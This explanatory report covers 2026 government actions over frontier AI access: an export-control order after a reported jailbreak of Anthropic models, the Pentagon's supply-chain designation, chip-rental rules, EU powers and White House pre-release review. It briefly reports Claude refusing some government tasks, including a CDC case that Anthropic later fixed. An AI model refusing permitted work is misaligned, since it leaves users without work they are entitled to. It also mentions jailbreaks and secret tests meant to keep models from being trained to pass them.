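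The company also made four broader commitments. It will give government partners early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to the models' safeguards, and assign staff to help test both. It will tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and share its reports on misuse with them before publishing. It will set up teams and provide computing power for joint research. It will work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

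Some of this was already happening, because Anthropic had worked with the government on pre-release tests for nearly two years, so it is hard to tell how much the order achieved that ordinary negotiation would not have. Wingrove and Metz reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model gets approval from Trump admin* that it was unclear what the company had to do to satisfy the government. The clearest result is the new classifier, which directly addressed the reported flaw. The other commitments concern future models, which suggests the government used a dispute about one jailbreak to settle how it would deal with Anthropic in general.

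### Was it fast, precise, reasoned and reviewable?

Anthropic disabled the models within hours of receiving the order, three days after launch. If an attacker had been about to use Fable 5 against a power grid, a process that took months would have been too slow to stop the attack. Kessler told Congress that BIS had not put the order through the review by the State, Defense and Energy departments that licence applications receive, and that it didn't have to. Skipping the review saved time, but it also removed a chance for another department to notice that an order against foreigners would cut off everyone.

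The order was much broader than the stated risk, which concerned military intelligence in a small number of countries. It covered every foreign person in the world, including citizens of close US allies. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported offensive abilities gave BIS some factual basis for fearing diversion, but calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented. The order would also have let an American criminal keep using the jailbreak if Anthropic had been able to separate out its foreign users. Rozenshtein adds that barring foreign employees could keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw.

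The jailbreak is an even weaker explanation for including Mythos 5, because the model's cybersecurity users already had the relevant safeguards turned off. Semafor reports a different concern, that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. Export law routinely handles such problems. But an order covering a few partners would have been enough, and it would have let American hospitals and water companies keep the model.

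R Street argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as shipments that officials can track by serial number. A hosted model has a chokepoint too, since all its users depend on the developer's servers, which is why the shutdown worked so quickly. But Anthropic couldn't use that chokepoint to separate users by nationality. It could have applied the order more precisely if it had collected every user's nationality in advance, but then it would have held sensitive data on hundreds of millions of people in case the government asked it to exclude some of them.

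The order's weakest point was its explanation. Lutnick's letter named a category of risk but gave no evidence for it, and Commerce published no standard that other developers could use to judge how serious a jailbreak must be for the government to cut off a model. The dispute came during a feud between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which had designated the company a supply-chain risk earlier in the year. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models from other companies. This doesn't prove that the order was a punishment, but a published explanation would have made that easier to rule out.

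Anthropic chose to negotiate with the department that had issued the order rather than apply for a licence under a presumption of denial. The Next Web (2026) reports that one of its customers, the US legal-technology company Legion LegalTech, sued in Washington on 23 June to have the order set aside. Legion's platform depended on Fable 5, and it has employees in Canada. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports Legion's argument that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act. Such a claim may survive the Act's limits on court review. But Commerce withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, and a judge may now see little point in ruling on it. If a government can impose such orders overnight and lift them after a few weeks, it may never have to defend them in court.

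The House members raised a procedural problem that doesn't depend on the courts. They wrote that the Act requires consultation between agencies and public notice before the government identifies an emerging technology for control, and asked whether Commerce had done this. Kessler later answered that "is informed" letters don't need the usual review, which addresses the military-intelligence ground more clearly than the other one. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a statute to set out the process.

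### Using export controls against companies that refuse to cooperate

Officials have since presented the June order as a warning. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew BIS had tools to limit the spread of their models if they didn't follow the administration's supposedly voluntary framework for sharing models before release.

Emil Michael, under secretary of war, went further in October. He is a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI, where he is responsible for the government's relations with AI companies. (US government documents have used "super intelligence" to mean AI since that autumn, and the term doesn't imply a more capable kind of system.) The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate* reported his position from an interview. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*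 (Stan, 2026) reports that, when asked, he agreed export controls were an appropriate way to keep companies in line. He compared them with past limits on exporting encryption, and said that Anthropic had come under controls within two hours of refusing to pull back a jailbroken model.

Michael's account suggests that Anthropic had a chance to act first, which supports the government on that point. It also shows that Anthropic had only two hours, which is enough time to switch a model off but probably not enough to reproduce a jailbreak, compare it with what other models can do and decide whether the request is justified. A company in that position has to choose between withdrawing a product on evidence it hasn't checked and risking an order to withdraw it anyway.

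His comparison with encryption is imperfect, since those controls dealt mainly with products and code that people sent abroad. Using export controls to make companies cooperate can also go beyond what the regulation allows. BIS has to find an unacceptable risk involving military intelligence in the countries the rule names. A refusal to cooperate isn't such a risk in itself, though it can contribute to one if a company won't fix a flaw that foreign spies could use. That argument would be much harder to make about a company that had a secure model but declined to show it to officials before release. However, with so little court review available, the company might have to take its model offline before anyone tested the argument.

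## Other government powers that can cut access

The June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 applied to the company that runs them. Governments can also stop customers from buying a model, limit the computing power developers can use, or remove a model from a market. The US government used the first two powers in 2026, and the European Union has had the third since August.

### The Pentagon's supply chain designation

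US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms prohibited some uses, including mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon asked Anthropic in autumn 2025 to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. It argued that existing law was not written for surveillance with AI and Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably. It also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

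On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. When it refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designations on 3 March, under two laws that define the risk differently.

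| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a supply chain risk | An adversary may sabotage, maliciously add functions to or otherwise subvert a national security system | Any person may sabotage, maliciously add functions to, take data from or otherwise manipulate a covered technology product |
| Who decides | The defense secretary, after consulting procurement officials | The head of the agency, in this case also the defense secretary |
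| What that official must find | Exclusion is necessary for national security and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same |
| How fast it can work | At once, after a written finding and notice to Congress | At once, if the official finds an urgent national security interest |
| Where Anthropic challenged it | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
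| Result so far | Struck down in August 2026 | Upheld in September 2026; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

The process took two business days. Emil Michael, the official who later endorsed export controls as a way to keep AI companies in line, was negotiating the contract with Anthropic. He also wrote the four-page memo that assessed the company as a risk, and dated it the Monday after Hegseth's Friday announcement. Anthropic (2026) told the D.C. Circuit that it received a letter on 4 March but did not get the determination itself until 19 March. It therefore couldn't answer the Pentagon's reasons before the exclusion took effect.

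### Who lost access to Claude

Civilian agencies followed the president's post and cut off their staff's access within days, although § 3252 covers only the Pentagon's national security systems. The General Services Administration suspended all Anthropic models on its shared AI platform, the government's personnel office blocked Claude, and the Department of Homeland Security told its staff to set up firewall blocks. The Pentagon gave its own offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

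Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic went much further than either law, and the government later conceded that no statute authorised it. Government lawyers told the California court that the § 3252 designation left contractors free to use Claude for other customers, and even to write software for a Pentagon system under a general licence, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, from the law firm Wiley. But the broader announcement had already led more than 100 businesses to contact Anthropic with concerns, and one partner to switch to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

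The § 4713 designation still applies to contractors. A security firm that builds its product on Claude can sell it to a water company, but it can't use Claude on any contract that carries the ban. It is less clear whether the ban applies if the firm's accounting software runs on Claude and indirectly supports such a contract. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) predicts that some contractors will remove Anthropic's products entirely rather than work out which uses are banned.

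### Two courts, two results

In March the California court suspended the president's order, Hegseth's ban and the § 3252 designation, and on 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that all three were unlawful. She read § 3252 as a law against covert acts such as hacking, and so it didn't fit a company that openly insisted on contract terms. The Pentagon had also broken its own procedure. The risk assessment came from Michael, but its regulations require one from the under secretary for intelligence, and its notices to Congress didn't discuss any less intrusive measures.

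Michael's memo had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during military operations. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government didn't rebut, that it can't see, alter or shut down the government version of Claude once it is installed. The government version therefore differs from the hosted models that Anthropic switched off in June. The Pentagon and its contractors also test each new model before they use it.

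In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the § 4713 designation. It weighed the financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September, it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the installed model, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority still thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

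The decision depended on the meaning of "manipulate". Judge Gregory Katsas held that training a product to refuse tasks counts as manipulating it. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges feared that a defence system supported by Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. They cited tasks that Claude had already refused for government users. The California ruling describes one such case, in which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic fixed the problem.

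Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive acts, as the words around it in the law do. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being officially labeled a security threat.

The different wording of the laws explains why the courts disagreed about supply chain risk, but not why they disagreed about free speech. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. Michael's memo listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among its reasons, and the day after the designation he emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began using Mythos in April. The D.C. Circuit replied that the Pentagon had tolerated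 years of Anthropic's advocacy and acted only when the company refused a contract term. That explains well why the Pentagon would end the contract, but less well why it called a supplier it was still negotiating with a threat to national security.

The majority's reading could affect many other companies. National Law Review's article points out that a software supplier that can cut off a customer for non-payment or push an update might qualify as a risk. All frontier developers train their models to refuse some requests, so an agency that dislikes a developer's safeguards could use the same argument against it. The agency must still find that exclusion is necessary, but the D.C. Circuit accepted a "clean break" as reasonable without a system-by-system review of how the Pentagon used Claude.

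Both rulings remain in force. Anthropic has a permanent injunction against the California designation (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, 2026), while the other designation still binds contractors. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Three cases are limited evidence, though the dissent helps Anthropic's chances.

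### The November 2026 computing rule

A government can also restrict the chips that developers use to train and run their models. Chinese companies that can't buy the best US-designed chips have been able to rent them in data centres abroad. BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, restricted these rentals with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using remote access to get around limits on shipping chips. Unusually, BIS also announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule.

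The rule applies to data centres anywhere in the world. National Law Review (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence if it knows covered chips are going to a data centre that gives a restricted company more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in a group of countries that includes China. A Chinese firm therefore can't avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore, and the rule also covers access through an intermediary.

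Total processing performance measures a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI, scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 750 H100s. If a data centre in Finland rents 500 of them to a company in Shenzhen, the total is 7.9 million, which is below the threshold. If a second data centre rents the same company 300 more and the two share the company's workload, the total is about 12.6 million and the operators need permission.

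Data centres that don't share computing or workloads count separately, so a company could stay under the limit by renting smaller amounts in several places. This wouldn't help much with one large training run, because the chips have to work together. It might be enough for running finished models, since separate groups of chips can answer different users. The rule doesn't generally distinguish between training and running a model, but it excludes computing used only for certain commercial recommender systems, which suggest products or videos.

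The rule can also cover chips that are already installed, even if they arrived years earlier, because a foreign data centre's operator needs authorisation once it starts giving a restricted company more than the permitted amount of computing. Suppliers must keep records of how the data centre checks who owns its customers. If the data centre won't provide this information, its refusal counts as a warning sign that the supplier must resolve before going ahead. BIS can also send a supplier an individual letter requiring a licence, the kind of tool it used against Anthropic in June.

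BIS decides on licences case by case. It is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, two months after the rule took effect. Data centres that already served restricted companies have 90 days to get a licence, which VOA (2026) reports as a deadline of 17 February 2027, citing guidance that BIS issued on 1 December. The supplier or the data centre applies for the licence, so a Chinese developer depends on another company to apply. The limits on court review that protected the June order also apply to this rule, because it is based on the same export-control law.

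In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it easier to get a licence to send certain chips to China and Macau by replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. The November rule also repealed a 2025 framework that included a listed control on exporting model weights, which BIS had already said it would not enforce. Five months before the repeal, the government had used another part of the same regulations to cut off access to two models.

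It is too early to measure the effect on Chinese developers. VOA cites a Reuters report that GLM-5.5, the next model from the Chinese company Zhipu, had been due in November and was late, and that one anonymous source thought the restrictions could delay it until early 2027 or later. The rule probably wasn't the only cause of the delay, because it was only a week old when Reuters reported the delay, and existing services could continue until February. Another anonymous source, familiar with Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, said the time between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing.

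The effect will also vary by company. Paul Triolo, an analyst at a consulting firm, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres, while others train partly on Chinese hardware. Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems that use its chips. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the gap with leading US models to widen at first, but thinks the change could make Chinese developers less vulnerable to foreign restrictions later. Unlike an order to a model's host, the rule can delay a future open-weight model.

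### The European Commission's power over the market

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives the European Commission power over general-purpose AI models sold in the EU, wherever their developers are based. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a developer to comply with its legal duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the developer doesn't comply with such a request, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

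The legal test for withdrawing a model is vaguer than the test for a milder measure. The Commission needs an evaluation that raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, meaning one large enough to affect the EU as a whole, before it can demand that a developer reduce that risk. Article 93 requires only that restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model be "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably still expect strong evidence, because EU law requires public authorities to act proportionately.

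Before it acts, the Commission would normally gather evidence in stages:

1. It asks the developer for documents and information.
2. If these are not enough, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. It can demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code. A panel of independent scientists can prompt this step by issuing an alert.
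3. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, may open a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make its promises binding and close the matter.
4. The developer normally gets at least ten working days to respond before the Commission imposes a measure. The Commission can skip this in an emergency.

This takes much longer than the June order, which took effect in a few hours, but it gives the developer a chance to correct a mistake before customers lose the model. The developer can then ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision. Going to court doesn't automatically suspend the measure, so the developer would have to request a suspension separately.

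The EU AI Act defines "withdrawal" and "recall" for AI systems, such as finished products, but not for the models inside them. The developer of a hosted model could comply with an order by blocking customers in the EU, which is easier than sorting users by nationality because businesses usually have a billing address. Recalling an open-weight model would have little effect on copies people already have. The Commission has had these enforcement powers only since 2 August 2026 and does not appear to have used them to remove a model, so nobody knows how much evidence it would demand or how quickly it could act.

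### The Defense Production Act and emergency economic powers

Congress is considering powers to shut down AI models. Two older US laws could also affect access, although neither was written for that purpose. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities, and require companies to accept and prioritise contracts needed for national defence. Most of its powers expire unless Congress renews them.

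The Act is better suited to forcing a company to provide access than to cutting it off. At the February meeting with Anthropic, Hegseth warned that instead of using the supply chain designation, the Pentagon might invoke the Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without its restrictions. Lin later noted that calling Anthropic essential was hard to reconcile with calling it a threat. The government never did this, so no court has decided whether the Act would have allowed it.

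Anthropic could have contested such an order under the Commerce Department's rules for the Act, which let a company reject a priority order if the buyer won't accept its regular terms of sale. It could have argued that its ban on two uses was one of those terms. The government could have answered that the rule is about matters such as price and payment and doesn't give a supplier a veto over military policy. If the government won, it could also use the Act to reserve a large share of a company's computing for defence work. Other customers might then lose access for lack of capacity, even if no one ordered the company to cut them off.

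The only actual use of the Act on frontier models has been much milder. In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order that relied on the Act to make developers of the most powerful models report on their training and safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The president could restrict access more directly under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. He must first declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes at least substantially from abroad. He can then block transactions involving property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. This could cover a US company's sales to foreign customers, or Americans' use of a Chinese model. Blocking an American company from serving American users would be much harder to justify, because the transaction might involve no foreign interest.

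The Act also protects the exchange of "informational materials", such as publications and films. In 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exception to block restrictions on the video app TikTok. An AI company could argue that a chatbot's answers deserve the same protection, though the argument would be weaker for working attack code than for an essay.

The government has used this law to take foreign software off the US market. In June 2024, under an emergency order based on the law, the Commerce Department banned the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software to Americans and, after a transition period, from updating it. The same approach could work against a Chinese chatbot hosted abroad. The government has not publicly used the law to cut off a frontier model from a US developer, and in June it turned to export controls instead.

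## Government review before release and the list of trusted partners

The government powers described so far come from statutes, but since June 2026 the US government has also influenced access by making requests. It asks developers of the most capable models to let officials test them before release, and to agree with officials on which organisations, called trusted partners, get them first. No law requires developers to accept, but critics on the left and the right say that refusing isn't a realistic option.

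### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department's order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* attributes the change of policy to models that could find and exploit serious software flaws on their own, including Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that one early draft would have made the review mandatory, and that another, which Trump declined to sign in May, would have given officials 90 days with each model.

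The final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), applies to "covered frontier models", meaning models whose cyber capabilities pass a certain threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials and using classified tests. A model whose only dangerous capabilities were in biology would not qualify.

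Keeping tests secret makes it harder for developers to train models to pass them, and it avoids showing attackers what the government can detect. But outsiders can't check the results. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the country shouldn't accept high-stakes AI outputs purely on faith in institutions, but the public has little else to rely on when a test is classified. Developers are slightly better off, because the order lets agencies share assessments with them "as appropriate".

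A developer that takes part can do three things:

1. Ask the government whether a model under development counts as a covered frontier model.
2. Give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
3. Work with the government to choose the trusted partners.

The 30 days end when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. Suppose a developer plans a public launch on 1 March 2027 and wants its partners to have the model two weeks earlier. If the government takes its full 30 days, the developer has to give it the model by 16 January, about six weeks before the launch. The order sets no limit on how long the partner stage can last.

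The order also says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This is the White House's formal denial that it approves releases, but it covers only that section, and another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. Commerce was therefore able to impose export controls on Anthropic ten days later without breaking the order, even though the controls imposed the kind of requirement that the order seemed to rule out.

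### The unpublished framework

The order gave officials 60 days to design the details of the review with developers. On 4 August they presented the resulting framework to staff from several technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft (Forlini, 2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) adds that Nvidia's staff took part, and that the White House didn't plan to publish the document. Most public information about the framework therefore comes from unnamed people who attended the meetings or heard about them.

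The framework reportedly covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework doesn't clearly define either condition. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, only some employees can use it, and detailed logs record who does. Officials from several agencies take part, so no single office is responsible for the review.

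A developer and the White House could easily disagree about whether a model is state of the art. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would probably have to work with the administration, while Meta and SpaceX might not. A company near the boundary can't look up whether its model qualifies, though it can ask.

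Officials also encouraged companies to submit models close to public release. This spares reviewers from testing a version that will soon change, but they may not see a model until its developer has used it internally for months. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, wants developers to disclose any system that meets the threshold, whatever its stage of development. Its proposal would cover much more of companies' internal work.

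The framework exempts open-weight models. According to Axios, it states that nothing in it restricts open models once their developers have released them. This is a strange gap from a safety point of view, because developers can't withdraw open models after release, so reviewing these models beforehand is more useful than reviewing hosted ones.

There are two main arguments for the exemption. The first is that open models don't yet match the best closed ones from US companies (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, 2026). This argument will no longer hold if an open model passes the threshold that the NSA applies to closed ones. The second is that a voluntary review can't reach the Chinese developers who make many of the leading open models. Joseph Hoefer of the consultancy Monument Advocacy told Axios (*What Trump's AI framework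 means for China*, 2026) that it "was never going to be the right tool" for models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3. Reviewing only American open models would slow their developers while the Chinese alternatives stayed available.

Exempt developers still want to read the framework. Fortune (2026) reports that smaller and open-source companies fear that safety rules written with a handful of large firms will entrench those firms. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition from both left and right asked the White House in September to publish the framework, and that open-source developers had largely been left out of the preview. The order requires secrecy only for the tests, so the White House could publish the rules and keep the tests classified. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, wrote on 13 October that it had still not published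 the rules.

The administration has been more open about the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary agreement it reached with six companies in September. After a meeting on 3 December, it announced that each company would hire an external auditor by the end of the year and aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. These deadlines concern how companies monitor their models and don't affect who gets a new model first.

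### The limited release of GPT-5.6

The government began asking for staged releases before it had a framework. In June, two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) cites a memo in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model".

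On 26 June, two weeks after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government approved each company's participation, which would mean officials could veto a customer. OpenAI wrote only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government, which could also mean that officials just received a list.

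OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary but objected to it. It didn't want this kind of process to become the long-term default, because the process kept the best tools from users, developers and businesses. Altman announced the limited preview as "bad news". The company said it had agreed to a short-term step because this was "the strongest path to broader" availability (Fortune, 2026). This suggests OpenAI expected a slower or more difficult launch if it refused.

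The restriction lasted 13 days. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, citing a source who had spoken to Axios the day before. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said it had received a green light from government leadership, so the company as well as journalists used the language of permission.

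Altman said OpenAI had made many changes during its talks with officials, who included Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, so the talks seem to have led to more than a delay. If the changes fixed real weaknesses, they were well worth a 13-day delay. But because they were negotiated privately, other developers can't use them to work out what their own models would need.

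### Gold Eagle

The same executive order created a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, which the White House launched on 14 July as Gold Eagle. The Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon run it with AI companies, cybersecurity firms and infrastructure operators such as banks and utilities.

Gold Eagle is meant to reduce the duplicate reports and many false alarms that powerful models can create. If several organisations use AI to scan the same widely used program, they may all report the same flaw separately to a few volunteers who maintain the code. Participants in Gold Eagle coordinate their scanning and check whether reported flaws are real. Engineers from industry and government then decide which flaws to fix first and help fix them (Gold, 2026, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*).

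Gold Eagle and the review of new models come from different sections of the order. National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* stresses that the clearinghouse doesn't change the review process and that participation is voluntary. A bank that joins Gold Eagle to share information about flaws doesn't automatically become a trusted partner with early access to a model. But the two groups may overlap, because early access under the order is meant to strengthen critical infrastructure. The White House declined to name the companies in Gold Eagle, so outsiders can't tell how much the groups overlap.

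The order also directs Homeland Security to make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". The water company's engineer might one day get help this way, even though her employer is too small to interest a company that chooses partners by their reach. The order doesn't specify who would pay, or how a utility without a security team would use the model.

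### Who chooses the trusted partners

The order says developers will "collaborate with the Federal Government to select trusted partners". It doesn't say who decides if a developer and the government disagree. The only guidance on whom to choose is the purpose of early access, to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure. Almost any large company could claim to serve one of those aims.

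The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* reports that membership is highly sought after in corporate America and that confusion about the programme is widespread. Companies that want to be trusted partners don't know whether to ask the developer or the White House. By comparison, Anthropic's and OpenAI's own programmes now have application forms and published conditions, though both leave much to the developer's judgement.

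Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, reported on 18 July that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models. The best evidence is the return of Mythos 5 in June, when Lutnick attached a list of more than 100 organisations to his letter. A licence requirement was in force then, so the government had the legal power to decide who was exempt, but it had no such power over GPT-5.6.

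There are good reasons to give officials a role. They may know from classified intelligence which power companies foreign hackers are targeting, or that a foreign government controls a particular customer. And because a developer earns money from its partners, it may prefer a large customer to a vulnerable one. These reasons justify sharing the government's information with the developer, but they don't justify keeping the criteria secret, since publishing a general rule needn't reveal any intelligence.

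Critics worry about favouritism. Tom's Hardware reports that Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that officials could use the selection against companies that had "any sort of conflict with the administration". The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes a hypothetical administration that gives one political party early access to a model before an election, denies it to the other, and tells nobody. There is no evidence that this has happened, but no rule would require the government or the developer to disclose it if it did.

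RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* accepts that frontier AI deserves some security attention but objects that a narrow group is deciding, on terms others can't see, who may use the models. It says the likely results are fragmentation, exclusion and capture. Other countries have a further reason to worry, because in August it wasn't clear whether even a friendly foreign government could be a trusted partner.

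### How the UK lost access and regained it

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models under voluntary agreements with developers, often before release. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving the institute access first. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model.

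Later that month Politico reported that the National Cyber Director's office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from the institute until US authorities had tested them. A senior US official said the government wanted to secure American systems first, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. The official added that this had been US policy "with every new frontier model that comes out".

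That claim is hard to assess from outside. Only weeks earlier, the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. This fits the stated policy if US testers had already finished with Astra, but officials may instead have applied the policy unevenly. It's unclear whether a government request explains the case of Mythos 5.1. LBC, a British radio station, reports that it does, but Bloomberg reported that Anthropic gave the institute no explanation.

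In October, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he didn't name them all. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* cites a Telegraph report that the White House changed its policy after he lobbied for the change. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. Narayan avoided promising that the access would last. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* quotes him telling Bloomberg that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

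A short delay for foreign testers may be reasonable if US officials need time to repair their own systems. But it also has a drawback for the United States, because the British institute can find weaknesses that other testers miss, as its work on Fable 5's safeguards suggested. If the institute tests a model only after release, criminals may find those weaknesses first.

### Is it a licence in all but name?

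Critics on the left and right argue that the review works like a licence, though it isn't strictly one because US law doesn't generally prohibit releasing a frontier model without the government's permission. The Center for American Progress, on the left, makes this argument at length. On the right, the Foundation for American Innovation's post *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the executive order "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Its author had already argued this when Trump signed the order, before the action against Anthropic.

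Their argument has three premises:

1. The government asks developers to submit models or limit releases.
2. Developers have good reason to expect a penalty if they refuse.
3. Developers comply.

The evidence for the first premise is strong. OpenAI confirmed that it limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and a US official defended the request about British testers. Defenders of the review can correctly reply that governments often make requests of companies and that companies can decline them, so the argument depends mainly on the second premise.

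The June export order is the main evidence of a penalty. Anthropic lost access to two products for more than two weeks because of it, and OpenAI received a request within two weeks of the order. Industry executives told Ramkumar that bypassing the review would be risky, especially if someone later found a safety problem. Officials have since made the threat more explicit. Jeffrey Kessler in July and Emil Michael in October both presented export controls as a way to deal with companies that don't cooperate.

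The best reply, that the government didn't punish Anthropic for refusing a review, is now much harder to maintain because Kessler and Michael have tied export controls to cooperation in general. It was a reasonable reading in June. US officials had already tested Fable 5's safeguards, and by their account the order came only after Anthropic declined to deal with the jailbreak that Amazon had reported. This suggested that a developer could skip the review without fear if it released a secure model.

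The third premise has some support, but only from a few cases. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6, and Mint reports that Anthropic appeared to follow the request about British testers. No developer is publicly known to have refused. But a developer might comply because it agrees with the request, so compliance doesn't prove coercion. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview in April without any order. Both companies sell to the government and want its help against hackers and thieves, so they have reasons to cooperate even without a threat. OpenAI's case is stronger evidence of coercion because it complied while saying it would have preferred an open launch.

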